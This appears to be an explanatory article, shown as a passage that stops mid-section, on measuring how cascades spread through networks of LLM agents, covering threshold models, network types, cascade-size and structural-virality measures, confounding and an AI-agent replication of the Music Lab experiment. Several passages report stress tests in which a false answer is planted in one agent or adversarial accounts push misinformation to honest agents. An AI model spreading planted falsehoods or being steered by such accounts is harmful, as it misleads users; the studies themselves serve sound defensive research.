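# Evaluating populations of interacting AI agents: how cascades spread and how the network changes them

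## Agents, networks and what can be observed

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly, and in a population of agents, each one acts partly on what the others have done. Agents post on social platforms, hand work to one another in software pipelines and may settle on shared conventions. Evaluating a population means measuring the group, for example the share of agents that end up repeating a post or a mistake, or the number of early adopters needed before most others follow. These are population-level measures because they have no value for a single agent, and they can depend on which agents can see which others. In most language model evaluations, the evaluator instead tests one model alone on a set of tasks and scores its answers.

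In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave an example of what such a test can miss. There are 100 people in a square where a riot may start. One of them will break a window whatever the others do. Another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to a person who waits for 99. After the first person breaks a window, the others join one by one until all 100 are rioting. If the person who waits for one rioter is replaced by a second person who waits for two, the window still breaks but nobody joins. An evaluator who tested each person alone would find that one person in 100 acts in both crowds. The average number of rioters that people wait for is also nearly the same, 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second.

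An evaluator can still learn something about a group by testing its members. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* stresses cases where groups have goals or capabilities that nobody could predict from the individual systems "in isolation", which leaves open whether tests of how each system responds to others could predict them. In the simulations of *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), measurements of a single agent predicted how far a post would spread, provided that they covered how the agent responds when some of its contacts have already shared the post. An evaluator who had asked each person in Granovetter's square "how many others would it take?" would have found that nobody answered "one". To predict what the crowd would do, the evaluator would still have needed a model of how the answers combine.

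### Threshold models

Granovetter's model does this combining. A person's threshold is the proportion of the group that the person must see join before joining too. Write F(x) for the share of the population whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) for the share that has joined by step t. Everyone with a threshold at or below r(t) has joined by the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when it reaches a value at which F(r) = r.

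A small change in the mix of thresholds can make that stopping point jump. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increases to about six. Just above that value, it jumps to nearly 100. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. The city as a whole has the mix that should make everyone riot. But 37% of such crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so about half of them produce one rioter or none. Similarly, a single run with a single sample of agents is weak evidence about the pool they came from.

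In the basic model, everyone responds to everyone else. Granovetter called this "complete connectedness" and thought the assumption was often inappropriate. When he ran simulations in which friends had more influence than strangers, the most common outcome was a single rioter, in the same crowd that had previously produced 100.

### Kinds of network

A network, or topology, is the pattern of links that determines which agents can observe or contact which others. An agent's degree is its number of links, and a hub is an agent with far more links than most. Links may run one way, as when one account follows another that does not follow back. The accounts that matter for an agent's decision are then those whose actions reach it.

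Experiments often use four kinds of network. In a fully connected network, every agent is linked to every other, so 1,000 agents have 999 links each and 499,500 in all. A random regular network gives every agent the same number of links but picks the partners at random. With four links each, 1,000 agents need only 2,000 links in all. An Erdős–Rényi network links each pair of agents with the same small probability, so the number of links per agent varies, but not widely. If the average is four, about 18 agents in 1,000 have no links and about eight have ten or more.

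Heavy-tailed networks have many agents with few links and a few hubs with many. In 1999, Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed growing such a network by adding agents one at a time, with each new agent linking to existing agents with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. If 1,000 agents have an average of four links each, the biggest hub will typically have several dozen. A configuration model can also produce a heavy-tailed network. The experimenter sets each agent's degree (its number of links) and then joins the link ends at random. This can preserve the degrees of a real platform while randomizing the rest of the network's structure.

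*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) applies a threshold model to random networks. Each agent observes only its own contacts and adopts when at least a fraction φ of them has adopted. A single adopter can therefore tip an agent with k contacts only if φ is at most 1/k. At φ = 0.18, one adopter can tip an agent with five or fewer contacts, but a hub with 50 contacts needs nine adopters, and an agent in a fully connected population of 1,000 needs 180.

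Watts argued that a single seed can set off a very large cascade only if the agents that one contact can tip form a connected cluster spanning the network. With fewer than about one link per agent, the network is too fragmented for such a cluster to exist. With more than about six, at the same threshold, too few agents respond to a single contact to form one. Just below this upper limit, the population looks stable almost all the time. In one set of 1,000 simulated trials, Watts saw only one large cascade, which reached almost the whole network. An evaluator who ran 100 trials under those conditions would have about a 90% chance of seeing no large cascade.

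Heavy-tailed networks were harder to set off from a randomly chosen seed than Erdős–Rényi networks with the same average degree. Where large cascades were possible, though, a hub was a better starting point than an average agent. Near the limits of the range where they were possible, the hub's advantage was roughly the ratio of its degree to the average agent's.

### Simple and complex contagion

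Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion simple if contact with one adopter can be enough, and complex if it takes contact with two or more different adopters. A simple contagion may still take several contacts to spread, but they can all be with the same adopter. For example, if each contact with a carrier transmits a disease with probability P, then E contacts transmit it with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E, even if they are all with the same carrier. In a complex contagion, people may want to hear an odd story from a second person before they repeat it, or put off a costly or risky step until several friends have taken it.

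Centola and Macy also ask how contacts who have not adopted affect an agent's decision. These contacts have no effect if only the number of adopters matters. If the fraction matters, each one counts against adoption, so an agent with more contacts needs more adopters among them. Thresholds of one adopter among eight contacts and six among 48 are the same fraction, but adoption can spread along a single link only when one adopter is enough.

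A worked example shows how much this matters. There are 1,000 agents with four links each, and the first two adopters are linked to each other. In one version the agents form a ring, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side, and in the other they form a random regular network.

Suppose one adopting contact is enough for an agent to join. On the ring, the contagion advances two places per round in each direction, so four agents join per round and the remaining 998 take about 250 rounds. On the random network, each seed has three links to outsiders, so six agents join in the first round. Each of those has three further links, so about 18 agents join in the second round and 54 in the third. Growth slows only as new agents run out, and the whole population has usually joined in fewer than about ten rounds.

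If an agent needs two adopting contacts, the order reverses. On the ring, the agent on either side of the seeds is linked to both of them and adopts. This gives the next agent out its second adopting contact, so the contagion moves one place per round on each side and fills the ring in about 500 rounds. On the random network, the contagion can spread only if some other agent is linked to both seeds, which happens in fewer than one such network in a hundred. The cascade therefore almost always ends with only the two seeds adopting, out of 1,000 agents. The agents follow the same rule on both networks, so no test of an agent's rule could reveal the difference.

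Centola and Macy trace the effect to the width of the bridge between neighbourhoods, meaning the number of links it contains. Under a two-contact rule, a contagion needs three links to spread into a new neighbourhood. Two links tip the first agent there, and the third helps tip a second agent that already has the first as a contact. Neighbouring groups on the ring have exactly three such links. A long link to a random agent is a bridge of width one, which gives a simple contagion a shortcut but doesn't help a complex one. Creating that long link by moving one from the ring also breaks the local bridge.

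The ring result depends on agents that never break their rule. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reverses the practical advice when adoption is somewhat noisy, and favours encouraging long links over links that close triangles to help a behaviour spread. A simple calculation for the 1,000 agents makes this plausible. Suppose an agent with only one adopting contact still has a 5% chance of adopting in each round. On the random network, six agents have a seed as a contact at the start, so the chance that at least one of them adopts is 26% per round and about 95% over ten rounds. Every new adopter exposes more agents, the total grows by roughly a tenth per round, and the contagion would typically fill the network in under 100 rounds, while the ring would still need well over 400. This correction matters for AI agents because a language model can answer the same prompt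 differently from one run to the next, so an experimenter has to measure how sharp the agents' thresholds are.

### Cascades and herding

In all of these models, a cascade is the spread of a choice, message or error from agent to agent, starting from a few seeds. Economists use the term more narrowly. In models that Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published in 1992, people choose one after another, and each has some private evidence and can see the earlier choices. Herding means following those choices instead of one's own judgement. An informational cascade, the extreme form of herding, begins when earlier choices outweigh any private evidence the next person could have, so everyone from then on copies them.

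Suppose that people choose between two options in turn, and each sees the earlier choices. Each person's private evidence points to the better option two times in three, and people follow their own evidence when everything they know is evenly balanced. If the first two people choose alike, the third does best to copy them even against contrary private evidence, and so does everybody later. If the first two differ, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. Two people in a row are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so one sequence in five ends in a herd on the worse option. Copying is sensible for the individual, because someone deciding alone would be wrong one time in three. But 1,000 people who pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong, and the herd uses almost none of that evidence.

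Spread and herding can occur separately. An agent that checks a warning, finds it correct and forwards it takes part in a cascade without giving up its own judgement. Conversely, 1,000 agents that look at the same public count can all copy it in one step, with no chain of links between them. Watts presents his cascades as examples of the economists' concept, although the agents in his model have only a threshold and no private evidence to ignore. To identify herding, an evaluator has to know what an agent would have chosen without seeing the others, which requires testing the agent alone.

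### Three assumptions about visibility

In both Granovetter's crowd and the economists' queue, every agent sees everything that has happened so far. This is global observability on the agents' side, meaning that every agent sees the state of the whole population. It differs from assuming that the population is well-mixed, which means that any agent can meet any other. It also differs from global observability on the evaluator's side, which means that the evaluator sees every exposure (everything each agent was actually shown before it decided). All three assumptions hold when agents form a fully connected network, see all their contacts and run on software that saves every prompt, which makes them easy to confuse.

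Each can also be true without the others. Agents might be able to message only a few fixed contacts but see a running total of how many agents on the platform have adopted something. Every agent then knows the state of the population, but most pairs can never interact, and an evaluator who receives only the final total cannot tell what any agent saw when it decided. In a pairing game, software matches agents at random in each round and shows them only their partner's choice. Any two agents can meet, but no agent knows how popular a choice has become, and an evaluator who keeps only the final choices cannot tell who met whom. An experimenter may also run agents on a sparse network, show each of them the posts of four contacts, and save every prompt. The evaluator then has a record of everything each agent saw, but no agent sees beyond its contacts and most pairs never interact.

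A wrong assumption about what agents see can completely change the predicted outcome. For an agent that sees four contacts, a threshold of two adopters is the same as a threshold of half the agents it can see, and on the ring either rule leads all 1,000 agents to adopt. If every agent sees the whole population instead, everyone adopts at once under the threshold of two, but no further agents adopt under the threshold of one half.

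A wrong assumption about what the evaluator can observe doesn't change the outcome, but it makes the explanation unreliable. Suppose that ten agents repeat a claim after two of their contacts have posted it. The response rate is 50% if 20 agents saw those posts, but only 1% if 1,000 did. An evaluator who has only a list of the ten agents who repeated the claim can't tell which rate is correct.

*Superminds Test* (2026) calls the behaviour of agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, "fully observable" because the platform records every interaction with its time and author. A record of posts and comments shows what agents did, but it shows what they were exposed to only if it also includes what each agent read and passed over. Instructions are another gap. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that public traces alone rarely show whether an agent acted on its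 own decision or on a user's direct prompt.

### The case for population-level evaluation

Ng, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *Social Theory Should Be a Structural Prior for Agentic AI*, argue that what a system of agents does comes from interactions over time, not from the individual agents alone, and that each agent depends on its local neighbourhood in a network. Researchers should therefore build social structure into their models from the start, as a "structural prior". This implies that evaluators need measures of the population, such as the pattern in which something cascades through it, as well as a benchmark score for each agent. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, had already complained that much work on groups of language models uses the vocabulary of multi-agent systems research without engaging with its principles.

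In the model from *Social theory should be a structural prior for agentic AI*, each agent has a state, such as an opinion, and produces messages from it. These messages shift the states of the agent's neighbours. The links between agents can then change too, as when an agent stops following an account it has come to disagree with, and the cycle repeats. The way agents influence their neighbours draws on older models from mathematical sociology, in which people repeatedly move towards a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. In some versions, people also keep part of their original view.

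Ng and colleagues add four assumptions to this model, each of which contradicts something that evaluators of single models usually take for granted. Agents differ in their strategies, so they are not interchangeable draws from one distribution. Agents depend on one another through the network, so their results are not independent. Agents and the network change each other, so the process that produces the behaviour also changes. The distribution of behaviour drifts even without an outside shock, so a single measurement goes out of date. Ng and colleagues therefore propose evaluations that follow a population over time and take its network into account.

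Their position paper argues for a research programme. It supports the four assumptions with formal propositions and an analysis of data from Moltbook, where all four patterns appear. Such data can show that agents and their neighbours change together, but they are weaker evidence that different links would have changed the result, because neighbours may resemble each other for other reasons. The direct test is to keep the agents fixed and change only the network.

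Even when agents depend on their neighbours, an evaluation that ignores the network can get some results right. In the worked example, when one adopting contact was enough, all 1,000 agents adopted on both the ring and the random network. An evaluator who treated them as a well-mixed population would have been right about how many adopt but, on the ring, badly wrong about how long it takes. When agents needed two adopting contacts, the same assumption could have made the predicted number of adopters wrong by 998.

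## Measuring how something spreads

A network can change how many agents adopt something or only how long they take, so a description of spread needs several measures.

### Size across repeated runs

The final size of a cascade is the number or share of agents that have adopted by the time the spread stops. This size depends on whom the evaluator counts. *Diffusion Dynamics with Changing Network Composition* (2013) measures cascades of protest messages both by the number of users who sent a message and by the number who received one. If 20 users send a message and each has 50 followers who follow none of the other senders, the cascade has a size of 20 by the first count and about 1,000 by the second.

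Counting adopters in free text is also error-prone. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) describes exploratory runs in which a keyword detector found no honest agent repeating a piece of misinformation, although some posts restated it closely. A measure of similarity in meaning then confused posts that endorsed the claim with posts that rebutted it. Two language models acting as judges agreed on only 43.6% of the labels.

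Even when every adopter is counted correctly, cascades in the same population can reach very different sizes from one run to the next. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 agents 100 times, and 90 runs end with 10 adopters while the other ten end with 900. The mean is 99, but no run ended at that size or anywhere within the mean's 95% confidence interval, roughly 47 to 151, because the interval measures uncertainty about the average and not the range of outcomes. The median is 10, which does not reflect the large cascades. It is more informative to report that 10% of runs became large and that those runs reached 900 agents.

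*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) reports such a two-peaked distribution in groups of 30 agents that decided whether to believe a claim about the next day's temperature. Under identical conditions, claims of intermediate plausibility were widely adopted in some runs and rarely in others. Experiments on song recommendations show the same kind of unpredictability using parallel worlds.

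The probability of a large cascade is the share of runs that pass a chosen size. Any cutoff between 10 and 900 gives the same answer in the 90-and-10 example, but with other distributions the choice of cutoff can change the estimate, and studies choose very different ones. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* sets the cutoff at half of the agents. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) simulate spreading errors in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* and count a cascade once it has reached seven of 32 agents. The estimate also needs many runs. Ten large cascades in 100 runs are compatible with a true probability from about 5.5% to 17.4%, which is why Niu and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each condition.

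### Tipping points and speed

A tipping point is the share of initial sharers, or of committed agents, above which most of the population follows. Evaluators find it by repeating the experiment with different starting shares. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* defines it by cascade size, as the share of initial sharers at which the cascade reaches at least half of the agents, and uses 100 runs at each of 12 starting shares. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical mass of committed agents by probability, as the smallest share that overturns a convention in at least half of 200 runs.

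The two definitions can give different tipping points if an evaluator applies the first to the average cascade size over many runs. For example, if failed cascades end at 10% of the agents and successful ones at 60%, the average reaches half the population only when 80% of runs succeed. Under the second definition, the tipping point is at a lower starting share, where 50% of runs succeed.

The time a cascade takes to reach half of the population is often the easiest measure of speed to compare, because a few isolated agents can delay full adoption indefinitely. In the worked example of 1,000 agents, when one adopting contact was enough to make an agent adopt, the cascade took about 125 rounds to reach half of them on the ring and five or six on the random network.

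Some runs never reach half the population, so they have no time-to-half. If an evaluator leaves them out, a network on which 10% of cascades succeed quickly will look faster than one on which 90% succeed a little more slowly. Passaro and colleagues stop each simulation after 100,000 rounds and classify populations that haven't agreed by then as non-converged. Evaluators also need to define how long a round is. In Passaro and colleagues' pairing game, one round contains as many pairwise interactions as there are agents, which keeps the number of interactions per agent comparable between large and small populations.

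### The shape of a cascade

Two cascades of the same size can spread in different ways. One agent may send the message to all the others directly, or each agent may pass it to one or two others. Researchers describe this by drawing a cascade as a tree. The first agent is the root, and each later adopter is linked to its parent, the agent it got the message from. The depth of the tree is the number of links in the longest chain from the root. Its maximum breadth is the largest number of adopters at the same distance from the root.

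Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a measure that combines these aspects of shape. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of adopters in the tree:

ν = [Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ] / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of adopters and dᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path between adopters i and j.

Five agents make ten pairs. If one agent passes a message directly to the other four, the tree is a star. Four pairs are one link apart and six are two links apart, so the distances add up to 16 and the average distance, or structural virality, is 1.6. If each agent passes the message to the next, the tree is a chain. Four pairs are one link apart, three are two links apart, two are three links apart and one is four links apart, so the distances add up to 20 and the average is 2.0, although the size is still five. The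 gap widens quickly with size. For 1,000 agents, the star's structural virality is just under 2 and the chain's is about 334.

Depth alone can mislead. If 989 agents share a post directly from its author and ten others pass it along a single chain from the author, the cascade has a depth of ten. Its structural virality is only about 2.09, because nearly everyone got the post from one account. If the agent at the far end of the chain had started the cascade instead, the post would have reached the popular account after ten steps, and the average adopter would be about 11 links from the root. Structural virality would still be about 2.09, because it does not depend on which agent came first. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has odd cases too. For example, two large stars joined by one long path get a high score, although most of the adoption comes from two broadcasts.

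Goel and colleagues measured the structural virality of about a billion cascades on Twitter. Only about one in 4,000 reached 100 adopters, and these ranged in shape from almost pure broadcasts to branching over many generations. Even among picture and video cascades with more than 10,000 adopters, the median structural virality was below 3. In a sample of cascades with 100 to 1,000 adopters, plots of adoption over time were almost indistinguishable for the least and most viral cascades, so such plots could not have revealed these differences in shape.

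In a tree, each adopter has only one parent. This suits a simple contagion, but it misrepresents an agent that adopted because two contacts had. For complex contagions, an evaluator should record all the adopting contacts that each agent saw.

### Further adopters per adopter

Epidemiologists describe early growth by the reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects. For a message, it is the average number of further adopters per adopter. The useful figure comes from the first steps of a cascade, before it has used up its potential adopters. Averaging over a finished cascade doesn't work, because in a tree with one seed, every adopter except the seed has exactly one parent. The n adopters therefore have n − 1 direct successors in total, and the average is (n − 1)/n, which is just below one for any large cascade.

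If each contact adopts with probability β, a randomly chosen seed with an average of k̄ links produces r = βk̄ adopters in the first step. It might seem that the cascade grows only if r is above one. But agents with many links are more likely to receive the message, and they then pass it to more contacts than the average seed does. Goel and colleagues give the threshold on a random network as

c = 1 / [1 + (σ/k̄)²],

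where σ is the standard deviation of the number of links. On an Erdős–Rényi network with an average of four links, σ is about two and the threshold is 0.8. On a heavy-tailed network with the same average and a standard deviation of eight, it is 0.2. A message with r = 0.5 would therefore die out on the first network but could grow on the second. This formula is for simple contagion and very large networks.

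The reproduction number also reflects both how persuasive a message is and how many agents receive it. Niu and colleagues connected six copies of the model grok-4.3, planted a false answer in one of them and counted how many direct contacts accepted it. With two, four and five links per agent, the average number of contacts that accepted it was 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667. The averages rose only because extra links exposed more agents, as one third of the exposed contacts accepted the answer in each case. The agents compared reliability ratings in their prompts and followed them in all 420 decisions, so the experiment checks the mechanism but does not estimate how readily the model accepts false answers.

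Reach by degree is the share of agents with a given number of links that adopt. It can show spread among hubs that is easy to miss in the total size. In one of the networks that Passaro and colleagues use, agents with 36 to 100 links make up only 2.5% of the population, so that would be the final size of a convention that all of them adopted and nobody else did. If the software picks links at random, an agent's expected number of interactions is proportional to its degree, so these hubs average nearly 13 times as many interactions as agents with four or five links. Passaro and colleagues therefore compare agents both after the same number of rounds and after the same number of their own interactions. The second comparison removes differences that arise only because some agents have had more turns.

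### Comparing networks

Differential diffusion is the difference in how the same thing spreads among the same agents when only the network changes. To measure it, an evaluator keeps the model, instructions, content and seeds fixed, runs the population many times on each network, and reports the difference in a chosen measure and its uncertainty. The rule for choosing seeds matters as well as their number, because five random agents on one network are not comparable with five hubs on another.

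The networks being compared should also have the same average number of links per agent. In simulations from *An "Opinion Reproduction Number" for Infodemics* (2024), changing this average alone changed the shape of the cascades. The longest path peaked at an average of about four links per agent, and structural virality at about three. With many more links, the content could reach every receptive agent in a few steps, so the paths became short again. An evaluator who compared a sparse ring with a dense random network could not tell whether a difference came from the arrangement of the links or their number. Passaro and colleagues' networks average from four to almost 10,000 links per agent, so they also vary the number of links within one type of network to separate the two effects.

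Banerjee and Moghaddas kept the average fixed and changed only how the links were arranged. They compared a ring, where an agent's contacts are often linked to each other, with a nearly random network, where this is less common. In conditions where cascades sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, the mean final share of believers was 0.67 on the ring and 0.43 on the random network. When individual runs were compared across the two networks, the ring run was 37 percentage points more likely to have the larger final share than the smaller one. This second figure is useful because the final shares clustered around two values, so the mean does not describe a typical run.

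Networks with the same number of links can carry different amounts of communication. Niu and colleagues distinguish between giving every link the same exposure and giving every sender a fixed budget to divide among its contacts. In their model with equally susceptible agents, adding links raises the reproduction number in the first case but not in the second. In one set of simulations with a fixed budget, the probability of a large cascade still ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% across networks with different numbers of links.

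In a related comparison of one adversarial account with four, Usman and Williamson matched exposure, so twelve honest agents saw 60 adversarial posts in total in each case. If the four accounts had posted four times as much, any advantage could have come from the number of posts alone. On an opinion scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved the agents 0.057 points further towards the adversary's side than one account did, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.125. In a separate set of larger models, the difference was −0.040, again with an interval that included zero.

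Evaluators should calculate uncertainty from the number of independent runs, not the number of agents or posts, because agents in one run influence each other. Usman and Williamson collected 35,616 posts in their main experiment but treated them as 112 matched blocks, each with the same model, topic and random seed under every condition. They took the difference between conditions within each block, then repeatedly resampled the blocks to get an interval for the average difference. If networks are generated at random, evaluators should also generate several of each type so that one unusual network can't determine the result. Passaro and colleagues generated 200 for most combinations of network type and population size.

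The estimated difference between two networks in the probability of a large cascade can be uncertain even when it looks substantial. If 30 of 100 independent runs produce a large cascade on one network and 10 of 100 do on another, the estimated difference is 20 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 9 to 31.

### Separating shape from size

Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader simply because they contain more adopters, so comparing the structure of cascades of different sizes can mislead. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed Twitter data in which false news had appeared to spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true news. False news produced larger cascades, but the differences in structure almost disappeared when they compared cascades of the same size. In Goel and colleagues'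 data on videos, pictures, news and petitions, by contrast, differences in shape remained after matching.

In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul, Strogatz and Ugander explain the first result with a standard epidemic model in which everyone can meet everyone. Any cascade of four people that starts from one person involves three infections and four recoveries. A more infectious disease makes large outbreaks more likely, but it does not change how likely each possible tree is among cascades of the same size. If cascades matched by size still differ in shape, something besides infectiousness has probably changed, such as the network or the way agents respond to repeated exposure.

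An evaluator who compares networks should first report the difference in cascade size, then compare the shapes of cascades of equal size. Comparing only cascades of equal size would miss part of the network's effect, because a network that makes cascades larger has changed the outcome even if cascades of equal size have the same shape on both networks. Matching cascades by size may also be impossible when one network produces only cascades of about 10 agents and the other only cascades of about 900.

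### Missing exposures and missing links

A wrong assumption about exposure can reverse a comparison between networks. Suppose two networks have 1,000 agents each. On the first, 50 agents see a claim and 20 adopt it. On the second, 600 see it and 60 adopt it. The adoption rates among agents who saw the claim are 40% and 10%. An evaluator who assumes that every agent saw it will calculate 2% and 6%, so agents on the second network will seem easier to persuade, even though the higher figure comes from more of them seeing the claim.

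Missing links make spread look more like broadcasting than it was, because they break up chains more than stars. If the software logs each link with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it records every link of a ten-link chain only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). On average, two links are missing, so the chain of 11 agents appears as three separate cascades, and the one containing the original author averages 4.6 agents. In a star with ten links, where the author is linked directly to every other agent, each missing link removes only one agent, and the author's cascade keeps an average of nine of its 11 agents.

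Social media data often have a more systematic fault, which is that platforms usually credit every reshare to the original poster, turning any chain into a star (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024, *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*). A chain of 11 agents would then appear to have a depth of one instead of ten, and a structural virality of 1.8 instead of 4.0. Its size and timing would be unaffected.

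Researchers can try to infer the real parents, for example by assuming that people reshare from popular accounts or from accounts that posted recently. DeVerna and colleagues reconstructed 28,062 Twitter cascades under several such assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 users, two reconstructions of the same cascade typically had less than a fifth of their combined links in common. Depth, breadth and structural virality also changed with the assumptions, and the researchers had no record of the true paths to check the reconstructions against. An experimenter who saves every agent's prompts has much better data, but if a prompt contains the same post from three contacts, even a complete log may not show which of them influenced the agent.

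### Similarity without transmission

Agents that run on the same model may say the same thing without having communicated. If 600 of 1,000 agents give a certain answer when asked alone, and 700 give it after reading one another's posts, communication accounts for a net increase of 100 agents, not for all 700. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) uses independent decisions by the same model as this baseline. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) reconstructs cascades on Moltbook from phrases that posts share. Without a baseline, a method like this can count a model's habitual phrasing as spread.

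Usman and Williamson ran a control in which agents saw the topic but no posts by others. Compared with this control, a feed of popular posts raised the similarity of wording by 0.0082 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.0043 to 0.0121. Agents in the control also resembled one another somewhat, so only the increase is evidence of influence. The feed showed agents other posts and also ranked those posts by likes, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

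Linked agents may also have been alike before they were linked, which sociologists call homophily. Suppose half of a population runs on a model that posts a claim 80% of the time, and the other half on one that posts it 20% of the time. Agents link only to others on the same model, and no agent reads another's posts. An agent whose contact posted the claim still posts it 68% of the time, compared with 32% for an agent whose contact did not. An evaluator who looked only at the links and posts could conclude that contacts more than double the rate of adoption.

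*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that observational data alone usually cannot separate influence between contacts from the traits that led them to form a link. Separating them requires strong assumptions about how the process works or about whether the researcher has measured all the relevant traits. A stronger association in one direction along a link than in the other does not solve the problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that a shared environment can also be mistaken for influence. For instance, two linked agents may repeat a claim because both read the same news page.

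An evaluator who controls the population can avoid much of this by assigning links at random, so that linked agents start out no more alike than any other pair. Choosing the seeds at random also helps. *Product diffusion through on-demand information-seeking behaviour* describes an experiment that gave information about a new product to randomly selected people and tracked its adoption with unique voucher codes. With AI agents, an evaluator could give each seed a different made-up word to include in its message. An agent that later used one of these words would be very unlikely to have invented it, and the evaluator could trace the word back to its seed.

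## Song recommendations when every agent sees the same count

Researchers can detect influence by tracing messages from agent to agent, or by letting one group choose alone, showing other groups a running count of earlier choices, and comparing the results. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used the second method with 14,341 people in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Twenty years later, Hashemi, Ji, Chen and Macy adapted it to AI agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Their agents could see how often all earlier agents had recommended each song, so no network limited what they knew about the group.

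### Music Lab

The Music Lab website offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to as many as they liked and download any they had heard. In each of two experiments, about 1,440 people chose without any information about others. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu showed how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so comparing the worlds could show whether the same songs became hits each time, which can't be learned from the single history of a real market.

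In the first experiment, each person saw the songs in a grid, in random order. The second used a single column and, in the influence worlds, put the most downloaded songs at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in every influence world than among people who chose alone. The worlds also differed from one another more than random halves of the independent group did. Salganik and colleagues found that both effects were stronger with the sorted list. Songs that people favoured when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the least favoured rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

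### How human crowds correct themselves

Testing whether an early accident lasts requires comparing downloads over time within each world, because differences between worlds do not show it. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later half was closer to the ranking from people who chose alone. The later half matched that ranking nearly as well as a random sample of those people's downloads did.

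Music Lab ended while this correction was still under way, so van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people and seven pairs of options, such as two pieces of music. In each pair, the option that fewer people preferred when choosing alone started with about 93% of a made-up count. The better-liked option ended up with the majority in all seven pairs.

An early lead lasts only if people choose the leading option at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would choose an option without seeing others' choices, but it has received 95% of the choices so far. If 55% of the next people choose it, many of them are following the crowd, but its share still falls, so the people after them see a weaker signal.

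A simple rule shows how slow this correction can be. Let q be the share of people who would choose the option alone and s its current share of all choices. Each new person chooses it with probability

(1 − w)q + ws,

where w is the weight that people give to the count. If w is below one, the share always drifts back towards q, and after n choices the remaining gap is roughly proportional to n^−(1 − w). At w = 0.5, a gap that exists after 30 choices shrinks to about 20% of its size by the 720th choice. At w = 0.9, about 73% of it remains, and halving it would take more than 30,000 choices. A run of a few hundred agents can't distinguish correction this slow from no correction at all.

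A crowd stays with the less-liked option permanently only if people respond more sharply to which option is ahead. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) finds that this lock-in can happen when a narrow majority influences choices more than the difference in quality does. For example, people might choose the less-liked option 45% of the time when neither option leads. A narrow lead for that option sustains itself if it raises the share to 55%, but disappears if it raises it only to 48%.

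### The experiment with AI agents

Hashemi and colleagues used 48 new songs from the music generator Suno, because the models' training data might have included the original songs and their reputations. The agents received only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. The agent first picked four of the 48 titles, then read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent began.

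The researchers tested 13 models, with a single model behind all the agents in any one world. Each model went through 17 worlds:

| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, without counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles sorted by count, with counts |

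This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. In the influence worlds, agents saw the counts both when they picked titles and when they judged lyrics, so popularity could help a song at both steps. An agent could recommend only the songs it had picked, however good the lyrics of the other songs were.

Hashemi and colleagues use a song's share of recommendations in the independent world as a measure of its "intrinsic appeal". That share depends on how attractive the title is as well as on the lyrics, and it differs from model to model. There is no correct song to recommend, so the experiment can show that counts moved a population away from what it would have chosen without them, but not that the new choices were worse.

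### Divergence, unpredictability and self-correction

All three of the main measures compare how recommendations are distributed over the songs. Write p_w(i) for the share of recommendations in world w that went to song i, and p_ind(i) for the song's share in the independent world. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far an influence world has moved from independent choices:

D(w) = Σᵢ p_w(i) · ln[p_w(i) / p_ind(i)].

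It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. A song with no recommendations in the independent world could make it infinite, so the researchers add 0.5 to every song's count before calculating the shares.

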